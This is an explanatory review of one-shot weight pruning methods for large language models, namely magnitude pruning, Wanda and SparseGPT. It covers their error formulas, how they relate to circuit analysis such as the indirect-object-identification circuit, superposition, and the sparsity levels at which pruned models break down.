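# Post-hoc weight pruning of large language models and the legibility of what remains

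## What does it mean to prune a language model and then read what is left?

Pruning removes parameters from a neural network, most often by setting individual weights to zero. Engineers prune networks so that they take up less storage and need less computation to run. In *Sparsity in Deep Learning*, Hoefler, Alistarh and colleagues (2021) surveyed more than 300 papers and concluded that pruning could shrink a network 10 to 100 times without significant loss of accuracy. The methods SparseGPT and Wanda prune large language models in a single pass, without retraining.

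An older reason to prune a network is to understand it. In *Skeletonization* (1988), Mozer and Smolensky removed the least relevant units from small networks, hoping to describe what remained with a few rules. They were willing to lose some accuracy, since a simple network that is right 95% of the time may be preferable to a complex one that is always right. One of their networks sorted drawings of trains into eastbound and westbound using seven features, though two were enough. It relied on nearly all seven after ordinary training, but trimming left it with a sufficient pair in all 100 runs. Random removal would have done so 9.5% of the time. *Second order derivatives for network pruning* (Hassibi and Stork, 1992) also listed rule extraction as a possible benefit of removing weights.

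The train network's inputs had names, such as "open car" or "white wheels", so a person could read the answer from those that remained once the others were removed. A language model has a great many internal units, and they have no names. In 2021, Hoefler and colleagues still considered it an open question whether sparsity makes models with millions or billions of parameters much easier to interpret.

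### The parts of a transformer

A language model takes a text cut into tokens (words or pieces of words) and assigns a probability to every possible next token. Today's language models are mostly transformers. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes a transformer as a series of layers that pass information to one another through a shared residual stream. At each token position, the stream is a vector. In GPT-2 small, a 2019 model used in much circuit research, that vector has 768 entries, or channels. A layer reads from the stream by multiplying the vector by a weight matrix. It writes to the stream by multiplying its result by another weight matrix and adding the product to the vector. The stream is therefore the running sum of the token's initial vector and everything the layers have added so far, and it does no other computing.

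Attention layers move information between positions. Each consists of several attention heads, 12 per layer in GPT-2 small, which also has 12 layers. A head computes a query vector at the current position and a key vector at each position up to and including it. The better a key matches the query, the larger the share of attention A_ij that position i gives to position j. The head then writes

h(x)_i = W_O · Σ_j A_ij · W_V · x_j

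to the stream, where x_j is the stream vector at position j, W_V selects what to copy and W_O determines how to write it. Heads in one layer operate independently and their outputs add up.

MLP (multilayer perceptron) layers work on one position at a time. Each neuron takes a weighted sum of the stream's channels, passes it through a nonlinear function and writes the result back through a second set of weights. An MLP layer typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has channels, so GPT-2 small has 3,072 neurons per layer.

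Layer normalisation rescales the stream vector to a standard size before each layer reads it. This complicates many of the experiments below, because removing much of what the layers write shrinks the vector, and normalisation then amplifies whatever is left. After the last layer, a final matrix turns the stream vector into a score, called a logit, for each token in the vocabulary. A higher logit means a higher probability.

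### Pruning and sparsity

Pruning acts directly only on weights, so sparsity here means the share of weights that are zero. At 70% sparsity, 30% of the weights remain. The dense model is the trained model before pruning, with almost all its weights nonzero. The short post *The difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity* distinguishes weight sparsity from activation sparsity, in which each feature is active only occasionally, and circuit sparsity, in which most features have no connection to most others.

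Unstructured pruning removes individual weights anywhere in a matrix, while structured pruning removes whole neurons, attention heads or layers. Structured pruning leaves a smaller model that ordinary hardware runs efficiently, whereas unstructured pruning leaves scattered weights whose positions the computer has to store. The difference is just as large for someone trying to interpret the remaining model, because unstructured pruning can delete most of the weights and still leave every neuron and head in place, each with fewer connections.

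The matrix through which one MLP layer of GPT-2 small reads the residual stream has 768 × 3,072 entries, about 2.4 million. At 70% sparsity, about 708,000 of them remain nonzero, so the average neuron still reads from about 230 channels. This number of nonzero input weights is the neuron's fan-in, and 230 is a lot to inspect by eye. Weight-sparse training, which holds most weights at zero while the model learns, produces much sparser models. In the sparsest models from *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (Gao, Rajaram and colleagues, 2025), about one weight in 1,000 is nonzero.

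One-shot pruning removes some of a trained model's weights in a single pass, with no further training. Some one-shot methods first run a small sample of text, the calibration data, through the model to measure the inputs to each layer. Recovery training is any finetuning after pruning that regains lost accuracy, including distillation, in which the pruned model learns to imitate the dense one. Recovery training makes it harder to compare the pruned model with the original, because some of the differences come from the training rather than the missing weights.

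The usual check on a pruned language model is perplexity, which measures how badly the model predicts text. It is the exponential of the average negative log-probability that the model gives to each actual next token. A perplexity of 10 means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely tokens. Faumi and Sumanathilaka (2026), in *Mechanistic Failure Modes of Weight Pruning in Transformer Language Models*, measured a perplexity of 11.54 for GPT-2 on a collection of simple stories. It rose to 23.37 after they zeroed the 30% of attention heads with the smallest query weights. Because perplexity is an average over all tokens, it cannot show which abilities a model has lost, or whether it now reaches the same answers by another route.

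### Circuits and ablation

To study routes through a model, researchers treat it as a graph. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) defines the nodes as terms in the model's computation, such as neurons or attention heads, and the edges as the interactions between them. A circuit is a part of this graph responsible for some behaviour. *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning* (Bhaskar, Wettig and colleagues, 2024) includes sparsity in the definition, calling circuits "sparse computational subgraphs".

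The scale of the graph's nodes and edges differs between studies. Wang and colleagues treat an attention head at one token position as a node. Gao and colleagues treat a single neuron, attention channel, or read or write of a residual channel as a node, and one nonzero weight as an edge. A circuit of 20 nodes may contain many thousands of weights under the first definition but be small enough to draw on a page under the second, so circuit sizes from different studies are seldom comparable.

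Researchers test a circuit by ablating, or switching off, everything outside it. Zero ablation sets a node's output to zero. Wang and colleagues found the results noisy, perhaps because later nodes depend on the average output of earlier ones. Mean ablation replaces the output with its average, which removes only the part that varies with the input. A third method inserts the node's value from a different input. In *Weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, Drori (2026) searched for small circuits using zero and mean ablation. Zero ablation usually gave much smaller circuits at the same task loss, but Drori later suspected that mean ablation would have been more faithful to the model.

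That suspicion concerns faithfulness, meaning how well a circuit reflects what the full model does. A circuit can solve a task in a way the full model does not, so good performance on the task is weak evidence of faithfulness.

Ablation differs from pruning for compression, though many authors call both "pruning". Pruning for compression permanently deletes weights while trying to preserve the model's general ability. A circuit search uses ablation to switch off nodes or edges during a test, without changing the weights, and keeps only those needed for one task.

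### Indirect object identification

The most thoroughly studied circuit in a language model belongs to a small task called indirect object identification, or IOI. The model has to continue a sentence like this one:

"When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to ..."

The right continuation is "Mary", the indirect object, and the plausible wrong answer is "John", the subject. Wang and colleagues generated such sentences from 15 templates with random names, places and objects, and scored GPT-2 small by the logit difference, the logit of the right name minus that of the wrong one. The difference averaged 3.56 over 100,000 examples, or odds of about 35 to 1 in favor of the right name, and the right name had the higher logit in 99.3% of them. Other studies use their own prompts and scoring and report different baselines. Faumi and Sumanathilaka report 94.8%, and *Reading Task Failure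 Off the Activations* (2026) reports 79.7%, so a pruned model's score is meaningful only when compared with the dense score from the same study.

A person could solve the task by finding the names, discarding any name that occurs twice, and giving the one that remains. Wang and colleagues traced the computation backwards from the output and found 26 attention heads, of seven types, that carry out roughly this procedure.

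| Head type | Where it acts | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Previous token | "went", just after the first "John" | Copies information about "John" onto the following token |
| Duplicate token | second "John" | Attends to the first "John" and writes down its position |
| Induction | second "John" | Attends to "went" and signals the same repetition by this second route |
| S-inhibition | last token, "to" | Attends to the second "John" and steers the name movers away from that name ("S" is for subject) |
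| Name mover | last token | Attends to "Mary" and copies it to the output |
| Negative name mover | last token | Lowers the logit of the name it attends to |
| Backup name mover | last token | Copies the name if the regular name movers are missing |

With every other head mean-ablated, the circuit keeps 87% of the full model's logit difference. But when Wang and colleagues knocked out all the name movers at once, the logit difference fell by only 5%, because the backup heads took over. A search for sets of heads whose removal affects the circuit and the full model differently found gaps as large as 87% of the original logit difference. The circuit also leaves out the MLP layers, although the model cannot do the task when all of them after the first are removed. The circuit is therefore incomplete, though it is the best-known reference map available for judging what pruning destroys.

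### Why fewer weights might help, and why they might not

Frankle and Bau (2019), in *Dissecting Pruned Neural Networks*, considered three ways pruning might affect interpretability. It might expose a simpler function that superfluous parameters had obscured. It might make concepts harder to recognise, because a large network could have room to give each concept its own unit, while a network short of parameters would have to compress them. Or it might make no difference. In an image classifier, they found that the number of units matching a human concept held steady until about 90% of the weights were gone and accuracy began to fall, which supports the third possibility. However, they retrained the network from an early point after each round of pruning, a very different procedure from one-shot pruning of a language model.

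Pruning could make a model easier to read by reducing fan-in, since a person can follow each connection into a neuron that has only a few. Gao and colleagues add that training under this restriction discourages a model from spreading one concept over many channels. This second argument does not apply to one-shot pruning, which happens after the dense model has learned how to store its concepts.

The main reason for doubt is superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has units. A feature here is, roughly, a property of the input that the network represents as a direction in its activations. A space of n dimensions can hold only n directions at right angles to each other, but exponentially many that are almost at right angles. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, trained tiny networks to store five features in two dimensions. When all the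 features were usually active, the network kept the two most important and dropped the rest. When each was absent 90% of the time, it stored all five as a pentagon, with some interference between them. Neurons in such a network are polysemantic, meaning that each responds to several unrelated features. They also propose that real networks noisily simulate much larger sparse ones.

If that is right, a single weight in a dense model serves many features at once. Deleting it slightly alters many connections of the imagined sparse network rather than removing one, and the surviving weights are as mixed as before.

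*Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Turner, Wu and Batson, 2026) shows that weights can be misleading even when they connect parts with clear meanings. The paper rewrites a one-layer transformer in terms of "virtual weights", the direct effects of tokens and learned features on each other and on the output, obtained by multiplying the model's matrices together. The largest virtual weight from the token "IN" to the output favours the ending "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training text. This weight is a by-product of passing many connections through a narrow residual stream. Removing the 70% of virtual weights with the least effect raised the loss by only about 0.01 nats (the unit of log-probability), yet the remaining helpful weights still outnumbered the original model's parameters. Wanda and SparseGPT remove parameters rather than virtual weights, so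 the result applies to them only by analogy. It does show that most of a network's connections can be dispensable while the rest are still too numerous to read.

One response to superposition is to analyze a model in terms of features instead of neurons. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network, trained to rewrite a model's activations as a few active features from a large dictionary, in the hope that each feature has one meaning. Researchers dispute whether this change is always necessary. Arora, Wu and colleagues found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that MLP neurons are as sparse a basis as SAE features.

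### Four meanings of "legible"

Claims that sparse models are easier to read can mean at least four things, and evidence for one is not evidence for the others.

The weakest sense of legibility is that a circuit contains fewer weights. Gao and colleagues use the number of edges as their main measure, a natural choice for a reader who wants to trace every connection. But pruning lowers this count almost automatically. If pruning removes 70% of the weights throughout a model, a circuit with the same nodes will lose about 70% of its edges.

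Zhang (2026), in *Sparse but Not Simpler*, counts nodes rather than weights because nodes are the units a person has to interpret. The comparison is fair only between equally faithful circuits, since any circuit can be made smaller by letting it reproduce the model less well. Having fewer nodes at equal faithfulness is a harder standard to meet than having fewer weights, and unstructured pruning does not guarantee it.

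A third meaning is that the units can be understood individually, since even a small circuit could consist of units nobody can make sense of. Frankle and Bau tested this by checking whether the image regions that activate a unit overlap with regions that people had labelled with a concept. In language models, the evidence is usually a set of texts on which a neuron is active. Gao and colleagues describe one neuron that responds to both single and double opening quotation marks, and another that distinguishes between the two.

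In the most demanding sense, reading what is left means that a person can state the algorithm and use it to predict what the model will do on new inputs. The IOI circuit partly meets this standard. If GPT-2 small finds the answer by discarding the repeated name, then repeating both names should cause errors. When Wang and colleagues inserted a sentence that mentions Mary again, the model gave the wrong name a higher probability than the right one 23% of the time, up from 0.7%. When the inserted sentence was about John instead, the rate was 0.4%. But the model still got more than three quarters of the sentences right when both names were repeated, which the three-step procedure does not explain.

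## How do magnitude pruning, Wanda and SparseGPT choose the weights to remove?

Anyone interpreting a pruned model sees only the weights the pruning method kept, so the method's rule for choosing them matters. Magnitude pruning, the simplest method, removes the weights closest to zero. Wanda (from "weights and activations") and SparseGPT also use measurements taken on calibration data. All three in effect limit how much pruning changes the output of each weight matrix.

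Magnitude pruning, Wanda and SparseGPT all prune each of the model's weight matrices separately, because there are far too many possible sets of weights to search for the best one across the whole model. The pruning literature calls each of these matrices a layer, so one MLP layer of a transformer counts as two or more layers. Finding the best set of weights to remove is NP-hard even for a single matrix, meaning that nobody knows an efficient way to solve the problem in general. Practical methods therefore use approximations, as *Optimal Brain Compression* (Frantar, Singh and Alistarh, 2022) explains.

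### The damage to a layer's output

Let W be a weight matrix with one row for each output and one column for each input. Pruning changes W by some amount ΔW, so for an input vector x the output changes by ΔW x. The squared length of that change, averaged over many tokens of text, is

E‖ΔW x‖² = tr(ΔW Σ ΔWᵀ), where Σ = E[x xᵀ]

Here tr is the trace, the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries, and Σ is the second-moment matrix of the inputs. Its diagonal entry Σ_jj is the average square of input j. Its off-diagonal entry Σ_jk is the average product of inputs j and k, which is far from zero when the two tend to be large on the same tokens.

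The formula comes from multiplying out the squared length, which gives a sum of products of pairs of inputs, with coefficients that depend only on ΔW. The damage therefore depends on the text only through the average product of each pair of inputs j and k, which is Σ_jk. For a single row whose weights change by d_1, d_2 and so on, the damage is the sum of d_j · d_k · Σ_jk over all pairs j and k, including j = k. The damage to the layer is the sum over its rows.

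Gupte, Zhang and Khalili (2026) derive this formula in *When Pruning Meets Interpretability* and show that the three methods differ in how much of Σ they use. The scores below are squared for easy comparison, which does not change the ranking of the weights.

| Method | Matrix used in place of Σ | Score of a weight w in column j | Surviving weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Magnitude | Identity matrix | w² | Unchanged |
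| Wanda | Diagonal of Σ | w² · Σ_jj | Unchanged |
| SparseGPT | All of Σ | w² / [Σ⁻¹]_jj | Adjusted |

Each method removes the weights with the lowest scores. *HASSLE-free* (2025) derives magnitude pruning and Wanda from an optimization problem. Magnitude pruning is the exact solution when Σ is the identity, and keeping only the diagonal of Σ gives Wanda.

Magnitude pruning needs no measurements of the inputs to a weight matrix. For a matrix with 4,096 inputs, a common size in models with 7 billion parameters, Wanda needs 4,096 measurements, one for each input, and SparseGPT needs about 8.4 million, one for each pair of inputs.

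In their proof, Gupte and colleagues set ΔW to −W at the removed weights and to zero everywhere else. That describes magnitude pruning and Wanda. SparseGPT also changes the weights it keeps, so its ΔW has many more nonzero entries, but the formula for the damage still holds.

### Magnitude pruning and Wanda

Replacing Σ with the identity matrix means assuming that all inputs are equally large on average and unrelated to one another. In large language models, the inputs are far from equally large. Once a model has around 6 billion parameters, a few channels of its hidden state take values about 100 times larger than usual, and setting those channels to zero severely damages its predictions. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *A Simple and Effective Pruning Approach for Large Language Models*, designed Wanda to account for these outlier channels. A tiny weight applied to one of them can contribute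 more to the output than a large weight applied to an ordinary channel.

Wanda starts by running calibration data through the model, in the original experiments 128 sequences from C4, a collection of web text. For each input j of a layer, it computes the norm ‖X_j‖, the square root of the sum of that input's squared values over all tokens. The score of the weight in row i and column j is

S_ij = |W_ij| · ‖X_j‖

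The squared norm is Σ_jj times the number of tokens, so this score ranks weights in the same order as the table's version. Within each row, Wanda sets the weights with the lowest scores to zero, for example the lowest half at 50% sparsity. It then uses the pruned weights to compute the next layer's inputs and repeats the procedure there. Wanda needs no gradients or matrix inverses, and it doesn't change the surviving weights.

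Taking the inputs into account can reverse magnitude pruning's choice of which weights to remove, even in a row of four weights. Suppose the weights are 0.8, −0.6, 0.5 and 0.1, the norms of their inputs are 0.5, 1, 2 and 12, and the target is 50% sparsity.

| Weight | Input norm | Wanda score | Magnitude pruning | Wanda |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.4 | Keeps | Removes |
| −0.6 | 1 | 0.6 | Keeps | Removes |
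| 0.5 | 2 | 1.0 | Removes | Keeps |
| 0.1 | 12 | 1.2 | Removes | Keeps |

Magnitude pruning and Wanda keep opposite halves of the row. If the inputs are uncorrelated, the squared output error summed over the sample is 1.0² + 1.2² = 2.44 for magnitude pruning and 0.4² + 0.6² = 0.52 for Wanda.

Correlated inputs can make Wanda's estimate wrong. If the inputs to the 0.8 and −0.6 weights always rise and fall together, the lost contributions mostly cancel because the weights have opposite signs, and the damage is only 0.04. If one input always rises as the other falls, the contributions add up and the damage is 1.00. Wanda's scores are the same in both cases because they don't account for correlations between inputs.

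The scores are exact when only one weight in a row is removed. Every product of two different changes is then zero, so the damage is w_j² · Σ_jj however the inputs are correlated. Roux, Zimmer and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Be Greedy, Just Relax! Pruning LLMs via Frank-Wolfe*, therefore describe Wanda as a greedy method, which makes the best choice for one weight and then repeats this for the rest without allowing for the weights already removed. *STADE* (2025) derives the same score for a layer with inputs that average zero and no bias term (a constant added to the output). If the inputs do not average zero, an adjusted bias could replace the constant part of a lost contribution, and only the varying part would count as damage.

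The results also depend on which weights are compared with one another. Magnitude pruning usually ranks all the weights in a layer together, whereas Wanda ranks the weights in each row separately. Sun and colleagues tested several groupings on Meta's LLaMA-7B at 50% sparsity. Ranking by row instead of by layer lowered perplexity from 7.95 to 7.26 with Wanda's score and from 17.29 to 13.41 with magnitude. The unpruned model's perplexity was 5.68.

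Ranking weights within each column gave a perplexity of 8.86 for all three scores: magnitude, Wanda and SparseGPT. Magnitude and Wanda produce the same ranking here because all the weights in a column are multiplied by the same input, so the input norm doesn't affect their order. For magnitude pruning, 8.86 is about half the usual perplexity, probably because ranking by column keeps the same share of weights for every input channel, including the outliers. Sun and colleagues found no similar advantage for ranking by row in image classifiers, so the benefit may be specific to language models.

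Ranking by row also leaves every output unit in a layer with the same number of inputs. In GPT-2 small at 70% sparsity, Wanda's published code would leave every MLP neuron exactly 231 inputs, even if the neuron needed only a few or was useless. Ranking all the weights in a layer together would allow the number to vary between neurons.

### SparseGPT

SparseGPT treats pruning as a regression problem. It looks for a sparse matrix whose outputs on the calibration data match the dense matrix's outputs as closely as possible, and it may change the surviving weights to improve the match. The formulas come from Optimal Brain Surgeon, which Hassibi and Stork developed in the early 1990s for networks with hundreds of weights. Optimal Brain Surgeon uses the Hessian H, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss, to find the weight whose removal increases the loss least after the remaining weights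 are adjusted to compensate.

For a whole network these formulas are approximate, because they treat the loss as quadratic near the trained weights. For one layer's output they are exact, as Frantar and colleagues point out, because the squared error really is quadratic in the weights and the dense layer starts with an error of zero. The Hessian is then the second-moment matrix Σ, apart from a constant factor that affects neither the ranking nor the adjustment. Removing the weight w_p from a row causes an error of

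ε_p = w_p² / [H⁻¹]_pp

provided that the remaining weights in the row change by

δ = −(w_p / [H⁻¹]_pp) · H⁻¹_:,p

where H⁻¹_:,p is column p of the inverse. The change to w_p itself comes out as −w_p, so the formula also sets that weight to zero.

The quantity 1/[H⁻¹]_pp is the average square of the part of input p that a linear combination of the other inputs cannot predict. SparseGPT's score is therefore Wanda's score with the full size of the input replaced by the size of its unpredictable part. If an input is large but nearly redundant, Wanda will tend to keep the weight applied to it, while SparseGPT can remove that weight with little added error by adjusting the other weights to compensate.

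Take a row with weights 1.0 and 0.4, whose inputs each have an average square of 1 and an average product of 0.8:

H = [[1, 0.8], [0.8, 1]] and H⁻¹ ≈ [[2.78, −2.22], [−2.22, 2.78]]

Deleting the 0.4 weight and leaving the other alone causes an error of 0.4² = 0.16. With the adjustment, the error is 0.16 / 2.78 = 0.0576. The 1.0 weight rises by 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.32, to 1.32, because the best linear prediction of the deleted weight's input is 0.8 times the other input. The remaining error comes from what this prediction misses.

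#### Making the adjustment affordable

Using these formulas to remove one weight at a time, each time choosing the one whose removal adds the least error, is too slow for a large language model. Different rows lose different weights, so each row needs its own series of inverse matrices. Deleting rows and columns from H⁻¹ does not give the inverse of the smaller H. Frantar and colleagues found a fast way to update an inverse after each removal, using one step of Gaussian elimination, but the total running time for a matrix with d_row rows and d_col columns was still proportional to d_row · d_col³. They could prune ResNet50, an image classifier, in a little over an hour on one graphics card. In a transformer, the running time grows with the fourth power of the model's width.

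*SparseGPT* (Frantar and Alistarh, 2023) reduced this to the third power by processing the columns of every row in the same order, from left to right. When the algorithm removes a weight, it adjusts only the weights further right in the same row. The adjustment is the best possible one for those weights, but it cannot repair as much because fewer weights are available. Since every row follows the same order, all rows can share one inverse at column j, which covers column j and everything to its right. For a square matrix with 4,096 inputs, sharing the inverses reduces the computation by a factor of roughly 4,096.

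The procedure for one layer is:

1. Compute H from the calibration data, add a small constant to its diagonal to keep the calculation stable, and invert it.
2. Score all the weights in the next 128 columns by w²/[H⁻¹]_jj, using the inverse that belongs to each column, and mark the lowest-scoring share for removal.
3. Go through those columns from left to right. In each column, set the marked weights to zero and adjust the weights to their right.
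4. Repeat from step 2 with the next 128 columns, scoring the weights at their new values.

*SpenseGPT* (2026) describes each finished column as frozen, meaning that its surviving weights keep their current values and only later columns can compensate for further removals. In practice, a program computes the whole series of inverses in advance from a single Cholesky factorization of H⁻¹.

SparseGPT chooses weights in blocks of 128 columns as a compromise. If it chose them one column at a time, [H⁻¹]_jj would be the same for every weight being compared and the rule would reduce to magnitude, as it did when Sun and colleagues ranked weights by column. Choosing for the entire matrix at once would ignore the adjustments made during pruning. Frantar and Alistarh found that both extremes gave clearly worse perplexity than blocks of a few hundred columns.

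Because SparseGPT works from left to right, it reduces the error to 0.0576 in the small example above only if the 0.4 weight comes first. If the 1.0 weight comes first, SparseGPT has already frozen it by the time it removes the 0.4 weight, and the error stays at 0.16. Real rows have thousands of columns, so most removals leave many weights to adjust. Frantar and Alistarh found that in most layers of OPT-2.7B, a model from Meta, SparseGPT's error was about 20% higher than that of an exact adjustment with the same weights removed.

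Layers do worse when the removals that cause the most error fall near the right edge. *ROSE* (Su and Wang, 2026) found such a layer in Llama 2 7B, where the error rose sharply late in the procedure as SparseGPT reached a block of unusually large weights with few columns left to compensate. Their method estimates in advance how much error pruning each column will cause and moves the worst columns to the front. In another layer of the same model, it cut the relative error at 70% sparsity from 0.088 to 0.072.

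#### Running cost

SparseGPT pruned OPT-175B, a model with 175 billion parameters, in about four hours on a single A100 graphics card. AdaPrune, an earlier method that also adjusts the surviving weights, took about as long on a model with 1.3 billion parameters. Wanda is faster still. Sun and colleagues measured 0.54 seconds to compute its scores for LLaMA-7B, against 203.1 seconds for SparseGPT. For LLaMA-65B, Wanda took 5.6 seconds and SparseGPT took 1,353.4.

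Those times exclude running calibration text through the model, which both methods require. When Su and Wang timed the complete procedure on Llama 2 7B, Wanda took 1.75 minutes and SparseGPT 4.76. For a researcher studying a pruned model of this size, the difference in time is hardly a reason to prefer either method.

### How closely the methods reach their goal

Gupte and colleagues measured the average squared change in layer outputs after pruning Gemma 2 2B, a small model from Google, to 50% sparsity.

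| Part of the model | Magnitude | Wanda | SparseGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early layers (0–8) | 57.36 | 31.87 | 26.66 |
| Middle layers (9–17) | 47.13 | 21.16 | 20.70 |
| Late layers (18–25) | 53.69 | 26.45 | 24.95 |

Most of the improvement over magnitude pruning comes from the diagonal of Σ alone. Wanda cuts the damage by 44% to 55%, and SparseGPT reduces it by another 16% in the early layers but only 2% in the middle ones. SparseGPT's advantage can be larger in particular matrices. In the attention output matrix of Llama 2 7B's second block, Su and Wang found that SparseGPT's relative error was 34% to 40% lower than Wanda's at every sparsity from 60% to 90%.

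A smaller change in each layer's output does not guarantee a better model. Roux and colleagues replaced the greedy choice of weights with a search that accounts for interactions between them. The search often found sets of weights with much lower layer error than Wanda's, but the pruned models could have worse perplexity. Their results were consistently better than Wanda's only when they protected the weights with the highest Wanda scores from removal. Protecting 90% of those weights and searching over the rest worked best. They suspect a mismatch between the error in each layer and the error of the whole model.

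Adjusting the surviving weights also changes the finished model less than you would expect from the formulas. When Sun and colleagues added this step to Wanda at 50% sparsity, the perplexity of LLaMA-7B stayed at 7.26 or rose to 7.32, depending on when they applied it. The adjustment helped a great deal at 70% sparsity, where the missing weights leave much more error to correct.

### What the choice of method means for a reader

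Wanda and magnitude pruning leave the surviving weights unchanged. The pruned network is therefore a subgraph of the dense model, and a reader can compare any remaining connection with the original. The input to that connection may have changed, though, because earlier layers have also lost weights.

SparseGPT's surviving weights cannot be read in the same way. In the two-weight example, the value 1.32 combines the original weight of 1.0 with 0.32 added to compensate for the removed connection, and the pruned matrix does not record the two parts separately. Su and Wang found that more than 80% of weights end up within 30% of their original values, so fewer than 20% change by more than that. Anyone who wants to know what a connection did in the original model has to look up its weight in the dense model.

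The added part also depends on the calibration text, where it works because the two inputs rise and fall together. On text where they are unrelated, the adjusted row has an error of 0.32² + 0.4² = 0.2624, worse than the 0.16 from deleting the weight without adjustment. With inputs of the same average size, the adjustment helps only if their average product is above 0.4. Circuit researchers usually study a model on narrow sets of prompts, such as the IOI sentences about Mary and John, whose statistics may be quite unlike those of web text. A connection that compensates well for a missing one on average could behave differently on the prompts under study.

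None of the three criteria favors units with a single, separate meaning. The damage formula measures only the length of the change in the output vector, and rotating the output space does not change that length. A change in a layer where each unit represents one concept therefore causes the same measured damage as the corresponding change in a rotated layer where each unit mixes many concepts. Individual units affect the problem only because certain matrix entries must be zero. This requirement could make units simpler as a side effect, but the criteria do not select for simplicity.

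These methods also don't select weights by their importance to a particular task. Wanda and SparseGPT score weights using averages over all the calibration text, which works against connections that are rarely active. Suppose one MLP neuron has an activation of 10 on one token in 1,000 and zero on the rest, while another has an activation of 0.5 on every token. Their mean squared activations are 0.1 and 0.25. If both feed the same output through equal weights, Wanda will remove the rare neuron's connection first. But on the one token where that neuron is active, removing its connection changes the output 20 times as much as removing the other would.

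The criteria also use no information about later layers. Frantar and Alistarh describe SparseGPT as entirely local, since it prunes each layer to preserve that layer's output, without using gradients from the final prediction. Two equally large changes to a layer's output therefore count the same, even if only one would alter the next token.

Changing the calibration data can make the same scores more specific. *ConceptPrune* (2024) applies Wanda's score to a diffusion model, which generates images, to remove a chosen concept. It measures the layer inputs on a set of prompts, then removes high-scoring weights from each row, whereas ordinary pruning removes low-scoring ones. The score helps locate weights involved in the concept, but the prompts determine which concept that is. The original Wanda and SparseGPT experiments on language models used 128 random passages of web text for calibration,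 so they did not target a particular concept.

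## How many weights can be removed before a large language model fails?

One-shot pruning can remove about half of a large language model's weights with little rise in perplexity, but most models fail between 60% and 80% sparsity. With further training, a model can lose 90% or even 99% of its weights and still predict text tolerably well. Its ability to solve problems and recall facts declines at much lower sparsity than its perplexity suggests.

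### The first results, from 2023

Frantar and Alistarh tested SparseGPT on OPT-175B and BLOOM-176B, the largest openly available language models at the time. Removing half of OPT-175B's weights with SparseGPT lowered its perplexity on WikiText-2, a standard set of Wikipedia articles, from 8.35 to 8.21. Removing half with magnitude pruning raised it to about 43,000, little better than picking a token at random from the model's vocabulary of about 50,000. Average accuracy on five tasks was 70.3% before pruning, 70.5% after SparseGPT and 31.1% after magnitude pruning.

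SparseGPT could remove 60% of OPT-175B's weights, or about 100 billion, with roughly the same rise in perplexity that magnitude pruning caused at 10%. Magnitude pruning worked better on BLOOM-176B, up to about 30% sparsity, but SparseGPT still reached 50% with a similar rise in perplexity.

Pruning harmed larger models less. At 50% sparsity, SparseGPT raised the perplexity of the smallest OPT model, with 125 million parameters, from 27.66 to 36.85, while the perplexity of OPT-66B fell slightly, from 9.34 to 9.32. Frantar and Alistarh guess that this is because large models have more parameters than they need. In *Semantic Retention and Extreme Compression in LLMs*, Laborde, Cousseau and colleagues (2025) warn that if the largest models use their parameters inefficiently, results from them may not carry over to models that use their parameters well.

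The LLaMA results from Sun and colleagues give some support to this warning. At 50% sparsity, Wanda and SparseGPT each raised the perplexity of Llama 2 70B by 28%, from 3.12 to 3.98, although the perplexity of OPT-66B, a model of similar size, had not risen. The table gives WikiText perplexities for the smallest and largest of the original LLaMA models.

| Model (dense perplexity) | Sparsity | Magnitude | Wanda | SparseGPT |
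|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B (5.68) | 50% | 17.29 | 7.26 | 7.22 |
| | 60% | about 600 | 10.66 | 10.51 |
| | 80% | about 100,000 | about 5,000 | about 200 |
| LLaMA-65B (3.56) | 50% | 5.90 | 4.57 | 4.57 |
| | 60% | 9.34 | 5.83 | 5.82 |
| | 80% | about 20,000 | about 2,000 | 32.80 |

Removing 50% of a large model's weights can be better than using a smaller model. LLaMA-65B with half its weights removed averaged 66.7% on seven tasks, against 65.4% for the dense LLaMA-30B. This is no longer true at 80%, where the best result, a perplexity of 25.86 for Llama 2 70B, is far worse than that of the dense LLaMA-7B, which has about half as many nonzero weights.

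### Where one-shot pruning breaks down

In *Prune Gradually, Adapt Sparsely*, Randrianantenaina, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) measured how Llama 2 7B breaks down as weights are removed. They included ALPS, a newer one-shot method that solves SparseGPT's layer-by-layer problem more accurately. Each cell below gives the WikiText-2 perplexity, followed by the average accuracy on seven tasks. The dense model has a perplexity of 5.47 and an average accuracy of 60.2%.

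| Sparsity | Wanda | SparseGPT | ALPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 77.1 (35.3%) | 27.8 (41.7%) | 18.9 (45.4%) |
| 80% | 2,226 (32.3%) | 119 (32.5%) | 48.2 (36.9%) |
| 90% | 6,477 (32.6%) | 1,369 (32.2%) | 232 (32.2%) |

Solving each layer's problem better delays the collapse but does not prevent it. A common explanation is that these methods do not account for the final prediction, so the errors from individual pruning decisions accumulate as sparsity rises. Large models collapse too. At 90% sparsity, SparseGPT left Llama 2 70B with a perplexity of 268 and DeepSeek-67B with 246.

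### Pruning with further training

Three recent methods go further by training the model on next-token prediction while they prune it.

- **ELSA**, from *The Unseen Frontier* (2025), uses ADMM (the alternating direction method of multipliers), an optimization technique that trains the weights while pulling them towards a sparse copy of the model.
- **ETAPS**, from Randrianantenaina and colleagues, removes weights in 32 steps. It scores each weight by its magnitude times the average size of its gradient, and it trains a small, fixed number of the surviving weights between steps.
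- **BEST**, from Jang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden in Plain Sight*, removes weights in 50 steps during the first half of training. Its score is ½·v·w², where w is the weight and v is a running average of its squared gradient. The training algorithm already keeps that average, so the score costs almost nothing to compute.

Unlike the scores of Wanda and SparseGPT, those of ETAPS and BEST reflect a weight's effect on the model's final prediction. Both methods also follow the same schedule. After step i of P, the sparsity is

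S_i = S_max · [1 − (1 − i/P)³]

The schedule removes weights quickly at first, while there are many to spare, and slowly towards the end. With a target of 90% sparsity, the model reaches 79% halfway through.

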